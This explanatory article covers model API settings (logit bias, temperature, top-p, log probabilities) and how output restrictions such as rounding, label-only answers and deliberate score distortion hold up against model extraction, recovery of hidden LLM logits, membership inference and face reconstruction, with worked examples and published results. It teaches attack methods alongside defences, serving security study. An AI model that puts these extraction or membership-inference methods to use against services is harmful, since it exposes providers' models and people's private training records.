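# Input controls and output restrictions in model APIs: logit bias, coarsened probabilities and withheld information

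## What a caller can set and what the interface returns

An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another and get answers back. Companies such as OpenAI and Google keep their large language models on their own machines and sell access through an API. The customer's program (the caller) sends text and a few settings, and receives text and sometimes numbers. The company decides which settings a caller may change and how much of what the model computed to return.

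What a caller can set and what the interface returns are usually ordinary product decisions. They also affect security, because a caller can learn about a hosted model only by sending requests and studying the answers. A company can make each answer less informative, but whether that is enough to protect the model depends on which requests the company allows.

### From a request to a token

When a caller sends a question, the service first cuts the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which for GPT-4 holds about 100,000 tokens according to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). The model passes the tokens through its layers to produce a single vector of h numbers, from which it predicts the next token. The number h, called the hidden width, is small compared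 with the vocabulary. The paper gives the LLaMA models as an example, with widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000.

A final matrix, with one row for every token in the vocabulary, turns this vector into a score for each token, called its logit and written z. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, gives a toy example with a hidden width of two. The vector is (1.0, 0.5), the row for one token is (2.0, 1.0), and the logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The rows stay fixed after training, while the vector changes with the text.

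Logits can be negative and have no fixed total. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_l)]

where l is the size of the vocabulary. Because every logit appears in the denominator, raising one token's logit lowers the probability of all the others.

The service then picks a token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It appends the token to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Hydari and Iqbal explain that, under controlled conditions, everything up to the probabilities is deterministic and only the draw is random. In a hosted service, small numerical differences between runs can also shift the probabilities slightly.

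In a model with a vocabulary of four tokens, A, B, C and D might have logits 3.0, 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 for some request. Their exponentials are 20.09, 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to 29.49, so the probabilities are 0.681, 0.251, 0.056 and 0.012. An API that returns numbers usually returns the natural logarithms of these probabilities, called log probabilities (logprobs) and written y. Here they are −0.384, −1.384, −2.884 and −4.384. Each is the token's logit minus the same constant, 3.384, which is the logarithm of 29.49, so the gap between A and B is still 1.0. A caller who has all the log probabilities therefore knows all the logits up to an additive constant, which the softmax cancels.

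### Where the settings act

The first control to act is logit bias, a number b that the caller asks the service to add to a chosen token's logit before the softmax. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists allowed values from −100, which effectively bans a token, to 100, which effectively forces it. In the example, a bias of 4 on D raises its logit from −1.0 to 3.0. D and A then each have a probability of 0.408, and B's probability falls to 0.150.

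Temperature, written T, divides every logit before the softmax, so a lower T concentrates probability on the most likely token and a higher T spreads it more evenly. At T = 0.5 the four probabilities become 0.875, 0.118, 0.006 and less than 0.001; at T = 2 they become 0.493, 0.299, 0.141 and 0.067. OpenAI accepts values from 0 to 2. Division by zero is undefined, so services generally treat T = 0 as a request for greedy decoding or something close to it.

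Top-p removes unlikely tokens before sampling. The service ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities total at least p, and rescales those probabilities to add up to one. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed the method because the long tail of improbable tokens was unreliable and spoiled generated text. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, A and B together reach 0.932, so the service removes C and D.

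The order of the two steps matters because top-p works on probabilities that temperature has changed, as *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) explains. Temperature usually comes first, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). With T = 2 and p = 0.9, that order keeps C because A and B together reach only 0.792 after temperature is applied. The reverse order would discard C before applying temperature.

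Some services also return top-K log probabilities, the log probabilities of the K most likely tokens at each position. In the interface that Carlini and colleagues describe, the service adds the bias, applies the softmax, takes logarithms and reports the K highest values, so bias changes the reported numbers as well as the text. Their formula has no temperature, which corresponds to T = 1. Another service could report the values after temperature, so a caller has to know which convention applies before comparing numbers.

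### One answer in four forms

The table gives the example's answer in full and then in three reduced forms.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Log probability | Probability to one decimal | Top two log probabilities | Label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.681 | −0.384 | 0.7 | −0.384 | A |
| B | 2.0 | 0.251 | −1.384 | 0.3 | −1.384 | |
| C | 0.5 | 0.056 | −2.884 | 0.1 | | |
| D | −1.0 | 0.012 | −4.384 | 0.0 | | |

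Rounding is a kind of coarsening, which means returning less detail than the model computed. Here, rounding the probabilities to one decimal hides D altogether and leaves values that add up to 1.1. The amount of detail lost depends on which number the service rounds. Log probabilities rounded to one decimal would be −0.4, −1.4, −2.9 and −4.4, which fix every token's probability, including D's, to within about 5 per cent.

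Returning only the top two probabilities leaves the values for A and B exact. The caller can still work out that C and D share the remaining 0.068, but not how much each has. A label-only answer gives the most likely option without its probability. If the service instead sampled the token from the probabilities, the label would be A only about 68% of the time.

### Two kinds of limit

An input control limits which settings a caller may send, the values they can take and how they can be combined. The cap of 100 on logit bias is one example. An output restriction limits what a caller receives, whether by rounding or truncating values, adding noise, returning only a label or removing part of the answer. A limit on a setting can also act as an output restriction. OpenAI lets a caller choose how many top log probabilities to receive, but the maximum of 20 for each position restricts the output.

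Some rules allow an input setting only when the caller has not requested a certain output. Suppose a service accepts logit bias and returns only the top two log probabilities, which leaves out token D. A caller who adds 4 to D's logit brings D into the top two and learns the value the service withheld. Carlini and colleagues used this combination at OpenAI and Google to recover logits the services did not return. A service could keep both features and refuse only requests that use them together. Many combination rules have nothing to do with secrecy. For example, OpenAI requires a caller who sets the number of top log probabilities to switch log probabilities on, which keeps the request coherent.

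Providers may want to protect several things. One is the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training. OpenAI and Google did not publish the sizes of GPT-4 and PaLM-2, and Carlini and colleagues note that companies usually justify such secrecy by citing competition and safety, since a model is easier to attack when more is known about it. Model extraction means using a model's answers to recover its parameters or to train a copy that behaves like it. The training data may also be confidential, and an attacker can try to expose it through membership inference, which means working out from the answers whether a given record, such as a patient's file, was in the training set. Businesses that build products on a model often place hidden instructions ahead of the user's text and do not want competitors to read them. A provider may also want to stop rivals from copying its model's capabilities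 through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Rounding scores does little to prevent this if the rival needs only good text to train on.

Nearly every limit removes something honest callers use. A firm that sorts refund requests may want to act on an answer with probability 0.99 and send one with probability 0.681 to staff, which it cannot do if the API returns only a label. Researchers use scores to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Callers lower the temperature for repeatable answers, raise it for variety, and use logit bias to ban a word or restrict the model to a short list of labels.

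### The precedent in statistical databases

Computer scientists met the same problem decades earlier, in databases that answered questions about groups while keeping individual records secret. In 1989 Adam and Wortmann, in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, reviewed the defences and treated query restriction and output perturbation as separate approaches. Query restriction returns exact answers but refuses some questions, for example any question about too small a group. Output perturbation accepts the question and alters the answer, by noise or rounding. (Their other approaches were altering the stored data and modelling the whole problem at the design stage.)

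A minimum group size fails badly as an input control. Adam and Wortmann give the example of a snooper who uses a hospital database to find the diagnosis of a 42-year-old man employed by the ABC company. The snooper asks for the number of female patients and gets, say, 400. He then asks for the number of patients who are female, or who are male, 42 and employed by ABC. The answer is 401, so exactly one man fits the description. A third query adds a diagnosis of schizophrenia to the man's description, and 401 means that he has it while 400 means that he does not. All three groups are large enough to pass the rule. Researchers called such padding a tracker, and it worked even when the minimum was close to half the database.

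Limits on answers had a similar weakness. In 1980 Dorothy Denning's *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* traced the failures to one cause, the questioner's control over which records each query covers. If the service adds fresh random noise to each answer, the questioner can repeat the question and average the results. If it rounds, he can narrow the range by comparing answers to several related questions. Suppose the hidden count is 8 and the service rounds to the nearest multiple of 5, so the plain question returns 10. A questioner who can add groups of known size to the query finds that adding four records still returns 10, while adding five returns 15. Since 13 is the lowest count that rounds to 15, the hidden count is 8. Adam and Wortmann judged that rounding was not an effective control by itself, though they thought it promising in combination with others.

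Denning proposed denying questioners precise control over which records a query used. The database would compute each answer from a random sample of the matching records. The wording of the query would determine the sample, so repeating it word for word would return the same answer. With about 94 per cent of the records kept, the expected error in a frequency fell below 1 per cent for groups of more than 667 records. A questioner could still get new samples by rewording the query many times, then average the answers to reduce the sampling error.

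Tight restrictions also had drawbacks. A rule against overlapping queries stops trackers, but it also stops anyone from asking for the total salary of all employees and then of the men among them, and users who pool their answers can get round it. In 1983 Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, described a trade-off between the range of questions users can ask and the quality of the answers, which applies to model APIs almost unchanged. If users may combine conditions only with "and", never with "or" or "not", the database can safely release more tables and more accurate figures.

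The comparison with databases is limited because a database operator knows which records enter each answer and can check, with extra computation, whether the next answer would expose somebody. A company that serves a language model has no record of which parameters or training documents influenced a given token, so it can seldom tell in advance whether another answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal too much.

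### How much can one answer carry

A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most log2(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A full set of 100,000 scores stored as 32-bit numbers takes up 3.2 million bits, so returning only the token greatly reduces what the caller receives in a single answer. A token that the caller could have predicted carries almost no information, and when the service picks tokens at random, part of the information reflects the random draw rather than the model's scores.

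The ceiling applies to each token, however, so an answer of 500 tokens can carry up to 8,300 bits. A caller can also recover some of the information that a bare label omits by repeating the request. OpenAI's interface can return up to 128 alternative answers per request, so eight requests for the first token at T = 1 would give 1,024 draws. The share of A among them would typically be within 0.015 of its true probability, 0.681.

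Under greedy decoding, repeating a question yields only A, so the caller has to change the question. Choosing each question based on the last answer can then greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a hidden number has 1,024 possible values and the service returns only whether it exceeds a value the caller names. A caller who halves the remaining range each time needs ten questions to be sure of the number, compared with 1,023 for one who must fix them all in advance.

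An output restriction thus determines how many queries a caller needs to extract a secret. Adam and Wortmann measured security in the same way, treating a database as safer the more queries a disclosure takes. How much protection a restriction gives depends on the size of the secret. Whether one record was in the training data is a single bit. A hidden prompt of 200 tokens is at most about 3,300 bits and would fit into 200 bare tokens. The final matrix of a model with a hidden width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 410 million entries, and if each were an independent 16-bit number, a caller would need nearly 400 million bare tokens to carry them.

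## Rounded and distorted scores in classifier services

The classifiers that companies hosted in the mid-2010s had far fewer parameters to keep secret than a language model's final matrix. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" and "not spam", and the simplest had a few dozen parameters. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML let customers upload data, trained models on it and answered queries for a fee. They returned the predicted class along with confidence scores, which are the probabilities that the model gave to the classes. Amazon reported these scores to 16 significant digits.

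Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that a caller could compute such a model's parameters from its scores. They also tested the effect of rounding or withholding the scores. Their attacks on Amazon and BigML targeted models trained in their own accounts, and they told the affected companies in February 2016.

### Solving for the parameters

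The attack is simplest on logistic regression, a model for two classes that all the services offered. The input x is a list of d numbers, called features, such as a person's age and income. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and an intercept b (a fixed part of the model here, not the caller's logit bias), and converts the total into the probability p of one class:

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−(w·x + b))]

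where w·x stands for w_1 x_1 + … + w_d x_d. Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The caller knows both x and p, so each query gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the intercept. The caller can solve for all of them with d + 1 queries if the equations are linearly independent.

Suppose a model with two features has w_1 = 1.5, w_2 = −0.8 and b = 0.4. A caller who knows none of these numbers sends three inputs. The last two columns give the answers rounded to two decimals and the totals the caller would compute from them.

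| Input (x_1, x_2) | w·x + b | p | p to two decimals | Total computed from rounded p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.5987 | 0.60 | 0.4055 |
| (1, 0) | 1.9 | 0.8699 | 0.87 | 1.9010 |
| (0, 1) | −0.4 | 0.4013 | 0.40 | −0.4055 |

With exact scores, the first answer gives b = 0.4, the second gives w_1 = 1.9 − 0.4 = 1.5, and the third gives w_2 = −0.4 − 0.4 = −0.8. With rounded scores, the caller gets b = 0.4055, w_1 = 1.4955 and w_2 = −0.8109. The error is 0.3 per cent for w_1 and 1.4 per cent for b and w_2.

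The error would be larger for inputs with scores near 0 or 1. Rounding moves p by up to 0.005, which changes the computed total by about 0.02 when p is 0.5 but by about 0.5 when p is 0.99. The input (4, 0) has p = 0.998, which rounds to 1.00 and gives no usable equation. But the caller chooses the inputs and can use only those with mid-range scores.

A caller can also undo the rounding almost entirely. Starting from (0, 0) and raising x_1, the caller sees the reported score change from 0.60 to 0.61 at x_1 = 0.01756, where p must be 0.605. By repeatedly halving the interval, the caller can locate this point to within a millionth of a unit in about 20 queries. The result is an equation nearly as accurate as one from an unrounded score. Three such searches recover the model in about 60 queries, instead of the 3 needed with unrounded scores. The same method is used when adding records to a database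 query until the rounded count jumps. It depends on the service accepting finely graded inputs, and would be much less precise if x_1 could only be a whole number.

Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy a logistic regression from unrounded scores, and 113 for the largest. The copies gave the same label as the original on every input tested, and each would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not the amount of training data, so a customer could have a service train a model on a huge dataset and then copy it for a few cents. The caller can also choose all the inputs in advance and submit them as a single batch.

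By default, Amazon's service sorted each numeric feature into bins before applying the weights, which complicated copying the model. Tramèr and colleagues found the bin edges by searching for the values at which the score changed. Amazon also accepted queries with missing features and treated those features as zero, which let the researchers test one feature at a time. Copying a model trained on census records took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents.

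Decision trees required a different method. A tree sorts an input through a series of tests, such as whether income exceeds 40,000, until it reaches a leaf, an end point that holds a label and a confidence score. Every input that reaches the leaf gets the same score, so there is no equation to solve, but a long decimal such as 0.87342 can identify the leaf. The caller varies one feature until the score changes, narrows down the threshold by binary search, and repeats the process from each new leaf. On BigML, extracting a tree with 26 leaves took 1,722 queries.

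BigML made this easier by answering incomplete queries. When a query lacked a feature that the tree needed, the service returned the score of the node it had reached, so a caller could uncover the tree from the top down. The same tree then took 1,150 queries, and a larger one trained on tax data took 29,609 instead of 101,057. Tramèr and colleagues therefore listed withholding confidence scores and refusing incomplete queries as simple changes for services whose customers could do without those features. Refusing incomplete queries is an input control, and it would have more than tripled the number of queries needed for the tax tree.

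### Rounding and bare labels

Rounding probabilities did little to prevent equation-solving attacks. Tramèr and colleagues repeated the attack on softmax models, which extend logistic regression to more than two classes, with probabilities rounded to two to five decimal places. Rounding to four or five places made no difference, and BigML already rounded to five. Rounding to two or three places made the copied models less accurate, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone.

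Classification trees were more sensitive to rounding. For most of them, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack, because different leaves then had the same score and the caller could no longer tell them apart. Two trees became harder to copy only when scores were rounded to two decimals. On regression trees, which predict a quantity such as a price, rounding the confidence had no effect, because each leaf predicted a different number and the prediction itself identified the leaf. A service could round the predictions too, but customers are paying for those predictions.

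The effect of rounding depends on how the caller uses the score. If the caller needs it as a measurement, rounding only makes it less precise, and more queries can recover the lost precision. But some callers use the score to identify which leaf of a decision tree an input reaches. Rounding can give two leaves the same score, so a caller who changes one feature and moves between them will see no change.

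The most extreme form of rounding is to return only the label, which for a model with two classes is equivalent to rounding p to 0 or 1. The same search still works, but only at p = 0.5, where the label changes. Lowd and Meek published such an attack on linear classifiers in 2005. Every point it finds satisfies w·x + b = 0, so the attack determines w and b only up to a common multiplier, which is enough to reproduce the labels but not the scores. It needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving.

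Tramèr and colleagues also tried adaptive retraining, in which the caller trains a copy on a first batch of labels, queries the inputs the copy is least certain about, and trains again. The table compares the average number of queries with and without scores. The label-only figures come from adaptive retraining, except for neural networks, where choosing inputs adaptively gave little benefit over choosing them at random.

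| Model | Queries with scores | Agreement | Queries with labels only | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 100% | 827 | over 99% |
| Softmax regression, several classes | 260 | 100% | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Neural network with 20 hidden nodes | 5,410 | over 99.9% | 108,200 | 99.2% |

A hundredfold increase in queries gave little protection at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, since 26,000 queries would have cost $2.60. Tramèr and colleagues were less sure that copying a neural network from labels would cost less than paying for its predictions.

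### Training a substitute

Solving equations is impractical for large neural networks, which have millions of parameters. People usually copy one by distillation, training a second network, called a substitute, on the service's answers to many inputs.

Copying a classifier takes far fewer queries when the service returns scores as well as labels. Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, copied a classifier of handwritten digits trained on MNIST, a standard collection of such images. With scores, 300 images were enough for the copy to agree with the original on 97 per cent of the test set, while 19,200 images with labels alone gave 96 per cent agreement. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, where 4,800 queries with scores worked as well as 19,200 without.

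A classifier's scores carry more information than its label because they also describe the lower-ranked classes. *Black-Box Dissector* (Wang et al., 2021) gives the example of a photograph sent to a classifier of bird species. The two highest scores were 0.136 for Anna's hummingbird and 0.117 for the common yellowthroat, and different parts of the picture accounted for each. A substitute model trained only on the label "Anna's hummingbird" would learn nothing from the part that resembled a yellowthroat.

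Substitute training also tolerates rounding better than equation solving does. In *ES Attack*, Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2020) tested this with a method that needs no real images. It first trains a substitute on random noise images and the service's scores for them. It then adjusts the images until the substitute gives them a chosen pattern of scores, sends them to the service, and trains the substitute again on the answers. People cannot recognise anything in these images, but after many rounds a copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 84.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.1 per cent for the original.

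The table shows the copies' percentage accuracy under two output restrictions. In the last column, the service returned only the most probable class and its probability, and the caller divided the remaining probability equally among the other classes. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

| Dataset | Original model | Copy from full scores | Copy from two decimals | Copy from top score only |
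|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.9 | 93.2 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 80.8 | 80.3 | 69.6 |
| MNIST | 99.1 | 92.0 | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| KMNIST | 95.7 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 91.1 |

Rounding scores to two decimals had almost no effect on the copier. Yuan and colleagues tested coarser rounding on MNIST and KMNIST. Rounding to one decimal weakened the attack, but even with no decimals, where every score is 0 or 1, the copies classified over 80 per cent of images correctly. Equation solving treats each score as exact, so rounding errors directly distort the recovered parameters, whereas training fits a very large number of answers at once, so small errors largely average out.

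However, the attack took about 120 million queries for each of the three easier datasets and 750 million for CIFAR-10, which Yuan and colleagues priced at $30,000 and $187,500. They compared the copies' final accuracy, and with so many queries, a restriction that only slowed copying would hardly affect it. They also tried an input control called PRADA, a detector that checks for unusual patterns in the distances between a caller's queries. It flagged none of the 300,000 synthetic images they tested.

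### Distorting the scores on purpose

If rounding errors average out, a service could add errors designed not to. Between 2018 and 2022 researchers proposed several ways of doing so that were meant to leave the winning class in place for honest callers. (Differential privacy, which adds noise to hide the influence of any single training record, addresses another problem. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, a model whose weights are all set to zero reveals nothing about its training data, but a caller can still recover the zeros.)

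Lee and colleagues called their method deceptive perturbation. It replaces each probability y by

ŷ = α [y − β (s(γ s⁻¹(y)) − 1/2)]

where s is the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) and s⁻¹(y) is ln(y / (1 − y)). The constants β and γ set the strength and shape of the distortion, and α rescales the results so that they add up to one. Take true probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. The service would report 0.52, 0.22 and 0.25. The first class still wins, but the third now appears more likely than the second. The caller cannot simply reverse the formula, because over part of the range two different true values produce the same reported one.

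After 19,200 queries, a copy of the protected MNIST digit classifier agreed with the original on 68 per cent of test images, compared with 93 per cent without the defence. For CIFAR-10, the defence reduced agreement from 82 to 40 per cent. It did not reduce the protected model's own accuracy on MNIST, and lowered it from 75 to 73 per cent on CIFAR-10.

Accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, though, and the scores themselves were heavily distorted. On MNIST, they changed by an average of 0.17 per class, or 1.7 across the ten classes, out of a maximum possible total of 2. For an image the model classified with near certainty, a change that large would lower the winning class's score from nearly 1 to about 0.15, making the scores unusable for the firm that sorts refund requests by score.

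A copier can ignore the distorted scores and use only the labels. Lee and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, along with more complex methods such as training a network to reverse the distortion. The more complex methods reached at most 22 per cent agreement, while labels alone reached 78 per cent, close to the 82 per cent for an unprotected service. Lee and colleagues expected this, as they aimed to make the scores useless to a copier so that copying would take 4 to 64 times as many queries. Returning only labels would give the same protection, and customers would at least know that they were not receiving scores.

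Prediction poisoning, a method by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, targets the copier's training process. A network learns in small steps, and the scores it is trained on determine the direction of each step, called the gradient. The service looks for false scores, within a set distance of the true ones, that turn this direction as far as possible from the correct one. It does not have the copier's network, so it does the calculation on a stand-in. This is slow because it requires a separate pass through the stand-in for every class.

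Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, reduced the computation this requires with gradient redirection. The service picks a direction in which to push the copier's parameters and calculates how much each class's score contributes to a push that way. It then moves probability from the classes that contribute least to the one that contributes most, until the total change reaches a fixed limit. With true scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a limit of 0.2, it might move 0.1 from the first class to the third, which changes two scores by 0.1 each. Mazeika and colleagues proved that no other change within the limit produces a stronger push in the chosen direction. The extra computation is roughly that of three more passes through the stand-in, however many classes there are.

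They measured how much the defence degraded the service by the total change in the scores and by the increase in the service's own error rate. The table gives the copy's percentage error rate when the copier queried with images of the right kinds of object. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and CUB200 contains photographs of 200 bird species.

| Dataset | No defence | Scores changed by 0.1 | Scores changed by 0.5 | Service's own error up 1 point |
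|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.5 | 36.5 | 44.1 | 43.4 |
| CUB200 | 40.3 | 41.8 | 55.6 | 54.1 |

Prediction poisoning did less on CIFAR-10, raising the copy's error to 9.5 per cent when the scores changed by 0.5 and to 12.6 per cent when the service accepted one more error per hundred predictions. But gradient redirection also had little effect when the scores stayed close to the truth. A total change of 0.5 means moving a quarter of the probability from some classes to others, so a score of 0.99 could come back as 0.74. Even then, the CIFAR-10 copy was right more than 84 per cent of the time. The test also favoured the defence, because Mazeika and colleagues trained the stand-in on the copier's own queries, assuming that the copier sends them all before starting to train.

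Gradient redirection sometimes changes the winning class, so a copier who discards the scores and keeps only the labels still gets some wrong labels, as do honest callers. When Mazeika and colleagues trained copies on labels alone, the copies had higher error in most settings than those trained on the scores, though they did better against the strongest distortions.

### Copying from labels alone

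The copiers in that experiment chose their images in advance and sent each one once. Wang and colleagues' method sends a photograph, gets a label, and uses the substitute to estimate which part of the picture produced it. It then covers that part and sends the photograph again. With the hummingbird hidden, the service may return "common yellowthroat", information that the missing scores would have supplied. If the label does not change, the substitute was relying on the wrong part of the picture, and training it on both versions corrects this.

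This method produced a CIFAR-10 copy with 80.5 per cent accuracy, using 30,000 queries and ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. Earlier methods reached at most 75.6 per cent from labels, and the original had 91.6 per cent. The gain was larger on the bird classifier, but the copy was still poor, with 44.4 per cent accuracy compared with 77.1 per cent for the original. Wang and colleagues also copied a commercial waste classifier sold through Amazon's marketplace, where their substitute beat those from two earlier methods by 12.6 and 7.3 percentage points.

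They then tried the method against prediction poisoning on CIFAR-10. At the stronger of two settings, the defence cut the accuracy of a copy made with an earlier method from 74.4 to 58.0 per cent, but the accuracy of their copy fell only from 80.5 to 79.2. The service's own accuracy fell from 91.6 to 89.5, a larger drop than their copy's. Another defence, adaptive misinformation, tries to recognise inputs unlike the training data and gives misleading answers to those. At its strongest setting, it lowered the service's accuracy by 6.4 percentage points and the copy's by 6.1.

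An attacker can copy an image classifier from its labels alone, even without photographs like those it was trained on. In *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) trained a second network to generate the queries. It starts from unrelated photographs or computer-drawn overlapping shapes, and learns to produce images that the copy spreads evenly over all the classes. They reported CIFAR-10 copies about as accurate as those from methods that use full scores. The attack took about 8 million queries, compared with 4 billion for an earlier label-only method. At the 2018 price given by Lee and colleagues, $1 to $10 per thousand image classification queries, it would cost $8,000 to $80,000.

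Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, had argued that every defence of this kind has some drawback. They treated copying a model as active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. For a model with one feature and a single threshold, the learner needs a number of random examples proportional to 1/ε to reach an error of ε, but only about log(1/ε) examples if it can choose them by binary search. Cutting the error from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent therefore takes about a hundred times as many random examples, but only twice as many chosen ones.

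A service can interfere with the halving by giving some wrong answers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that changing labels at random with a small fixed probability raised the cost of copying a linear classifier from $0.09 to $3.65 at Amazon's prices, about 40 times as much but still trivial. Making the changes depend on the input worked better against callers who chose their queries cleverly, but it did not stop callers who trained on ordinary examples. The service must answer those correctly most of the time to be useful to its customers, and a caller can use the answers as a training set. Sanyal and colleagues summarise the conclusion as "model extraction is inevitable".

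That holds only for a caller who has enough ordinary inputs and can afford enough queries. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) focuses its criticism on the first condition. It notes that active learning research reports less impressive results than model extraction research, although the two tasks are nearly the same. It argues that this is because many successful copiers began with data very like the original training set, so the experiments greatly overstated what the service had revealed. It recommends testing attackers who hold no such data, or at most about 5 per cent of it.

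On this view, someone who copies a photograph classifier gets little from the service except labels, which they could have paid people to write. A classifier of medical scans would be harder to copy, because outsiders cannot easily collect scans to send. Synthetic queries weaken that protection, but the published successes took millions of queries and involved small images in at most a hundred classes.

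## Label-only answers and the privacy of training data

A classifier of medical scans can reveal whose scans it was trained on. If a hospital trains a classifier only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training set learns that the person has the disease. The attacker often already has the record and needs to learn only whether it was in the training set, which the classifier's output can reveal even if it is just a label without probabilities.

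This attack, membership inference, works because models tend to overfit, meaning they fit their training records better than other records from the same population. One classifier of shoppers, trained by Google's service, gave the right class for 99.9 per cent of its training records but only 65.6 per cent of others. A model also tends to give a training record a score near 1 for one class, while it usually spreads a new record's probability over several.

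### Shadow models

An attacker who sees a score of 0.97 still has to decide whether that is high for this model. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, solved this with shadow models, which imitate the target but have training sets the attacker knows. The attacker trains several of them on similar data, using the same commercial service if the target's design is secret. He queries each one with its own training records and an equal number of others, and marks the answers "in" or "out". He then trains a second classifier to tell the two groups apart by their scores, which lets him judge a record with one query to the target.

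The researchers attacked models trained by Google's and Amazon's services, and neural networks of their own. Half the test records were members of the training data, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Precision is the share of records the attack called members that really were. On shopping records sorted into 100 classes, the median precision across classes was 94 per cent for Google's model and 74 per cent for Amazon's default one. An attacker with no similar data could make some by altering random records until Google's model classified them with enough confidence. This took 156 queries per record, and the attack's precision was still 90 per cent.

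The attack failed where models did not overfit. A Google model that predicted income from census records was 84.8 per cent accurate on its training set and 84.2 per cent on other records, and the attack's precision against it was 50.3 per cent. Precision also fell when there were fewer classes, from 93.5 per cent with 100 classes of shopper to 50.5 per cent with two.

Shokri and colleagues then restricted the answers of their own neural networks. The table gives the attack's accuracy, in percent, on the shopping records and on records of Texas hospital stays.

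| What the service returned | Shopping | Hospital stays |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 92 | 83 |
| Top three scores | 92 | 83 |
| Top score only | 89 | 82 |
| All scores, to one decimal | 89 | 81 |
| All scores, computed at temperature 20 | 84 | 76 |
| Label only | 66 | 73 |

Rounding had little effect because the attack works without precise scores. If members typically score 0.99 and other records 0.6, one decimal place is enough to separate them. Removing the scores weakened the attack much more, but it remained better than guessing because the model still mislabelled members and non-members at different rates.

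### Rounding and the reconstruction of faces

Rounding had looked more promising in 2015 against model inversion, an attack that uses a model's answers to reconstruct an input typical of one class. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart applied it to face recognition, where each class is a person. The attacker, who knows only a person's name, starts from a blank image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the model's confidence that the image shows that person.

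Researchers trained three kinds of network on photographs of 40 people, seven of each person. Workers hired online then compared each reconstructed face with five photographs. When the right person was among the five, workers picked that person up to 87 per cent of the time for the simplest network. The faces reconstructed from the other two networks were blurrier.

In these tests, the attacker had the model itself and could calculate how each pixel affected the score. Through an API, an attacker has to estimate this by changing the pixels one at a time and comparing scores. With about 10,300 pixels, each round of adjustments takes about 20,000 queries. Reconstructing a face from the simplest network still took only about a minute, but Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that the other two would take 50 to 80 days per face.

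Fredrikson and colleagues tested rounding on the simplest network. Rounding scores to the nearest 0.05 made the reconstruction unrecognisable, and with rounding to the nearest 0.1 the attack produced no image. A small change to one pixel moves the score by far less than 0.05, so the rounded score usually stays the same and the attacker cannot tell which way to adjust the pixel. They warned that they had not tried attacks adapted to rounding. An attacker could make larger changes, or search for the point where the rounded score jumps, as with logistic regression. By 2022 other researchers had built inversion attacks that needed only labels.

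### Noise that leaves the label unchanged

Shokri and colleagues' attack depends on a classifier that takes the model's scores as input, and small, well-chosen changes to its input can mislead a classifier. *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) uses this as a defence. The service trains its own membership classifier as a stand-in for the attacker's. For each query, it looks for a small change to the scores that leaves the stand-in close to 50–50 between "member" and "non-member". The changed scores must still add up to one, and the highest-scoring class must stay the same, since even a 1 per cent loss of accuracy may be too much in finance or healthcare.

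The service then decides at random whether to apply the change, with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a budget. Suppose the true scores are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the misleading ones are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The scores change by 0.30, 0.22 and 0.08, or 0.60 in total. If the budget is 0.30, the service can return the misleading scores at most half the time.

MemGuard can be applied to a trained model without retraining it. Jia and colleagues argued that it also gave a better trade-off than defences applied during training, which do not guarantee how far the scores will move. For the same average distortion of the scores, MemGuard reduced the accuracy of the score-based attacks they tested more than the alternatives did.

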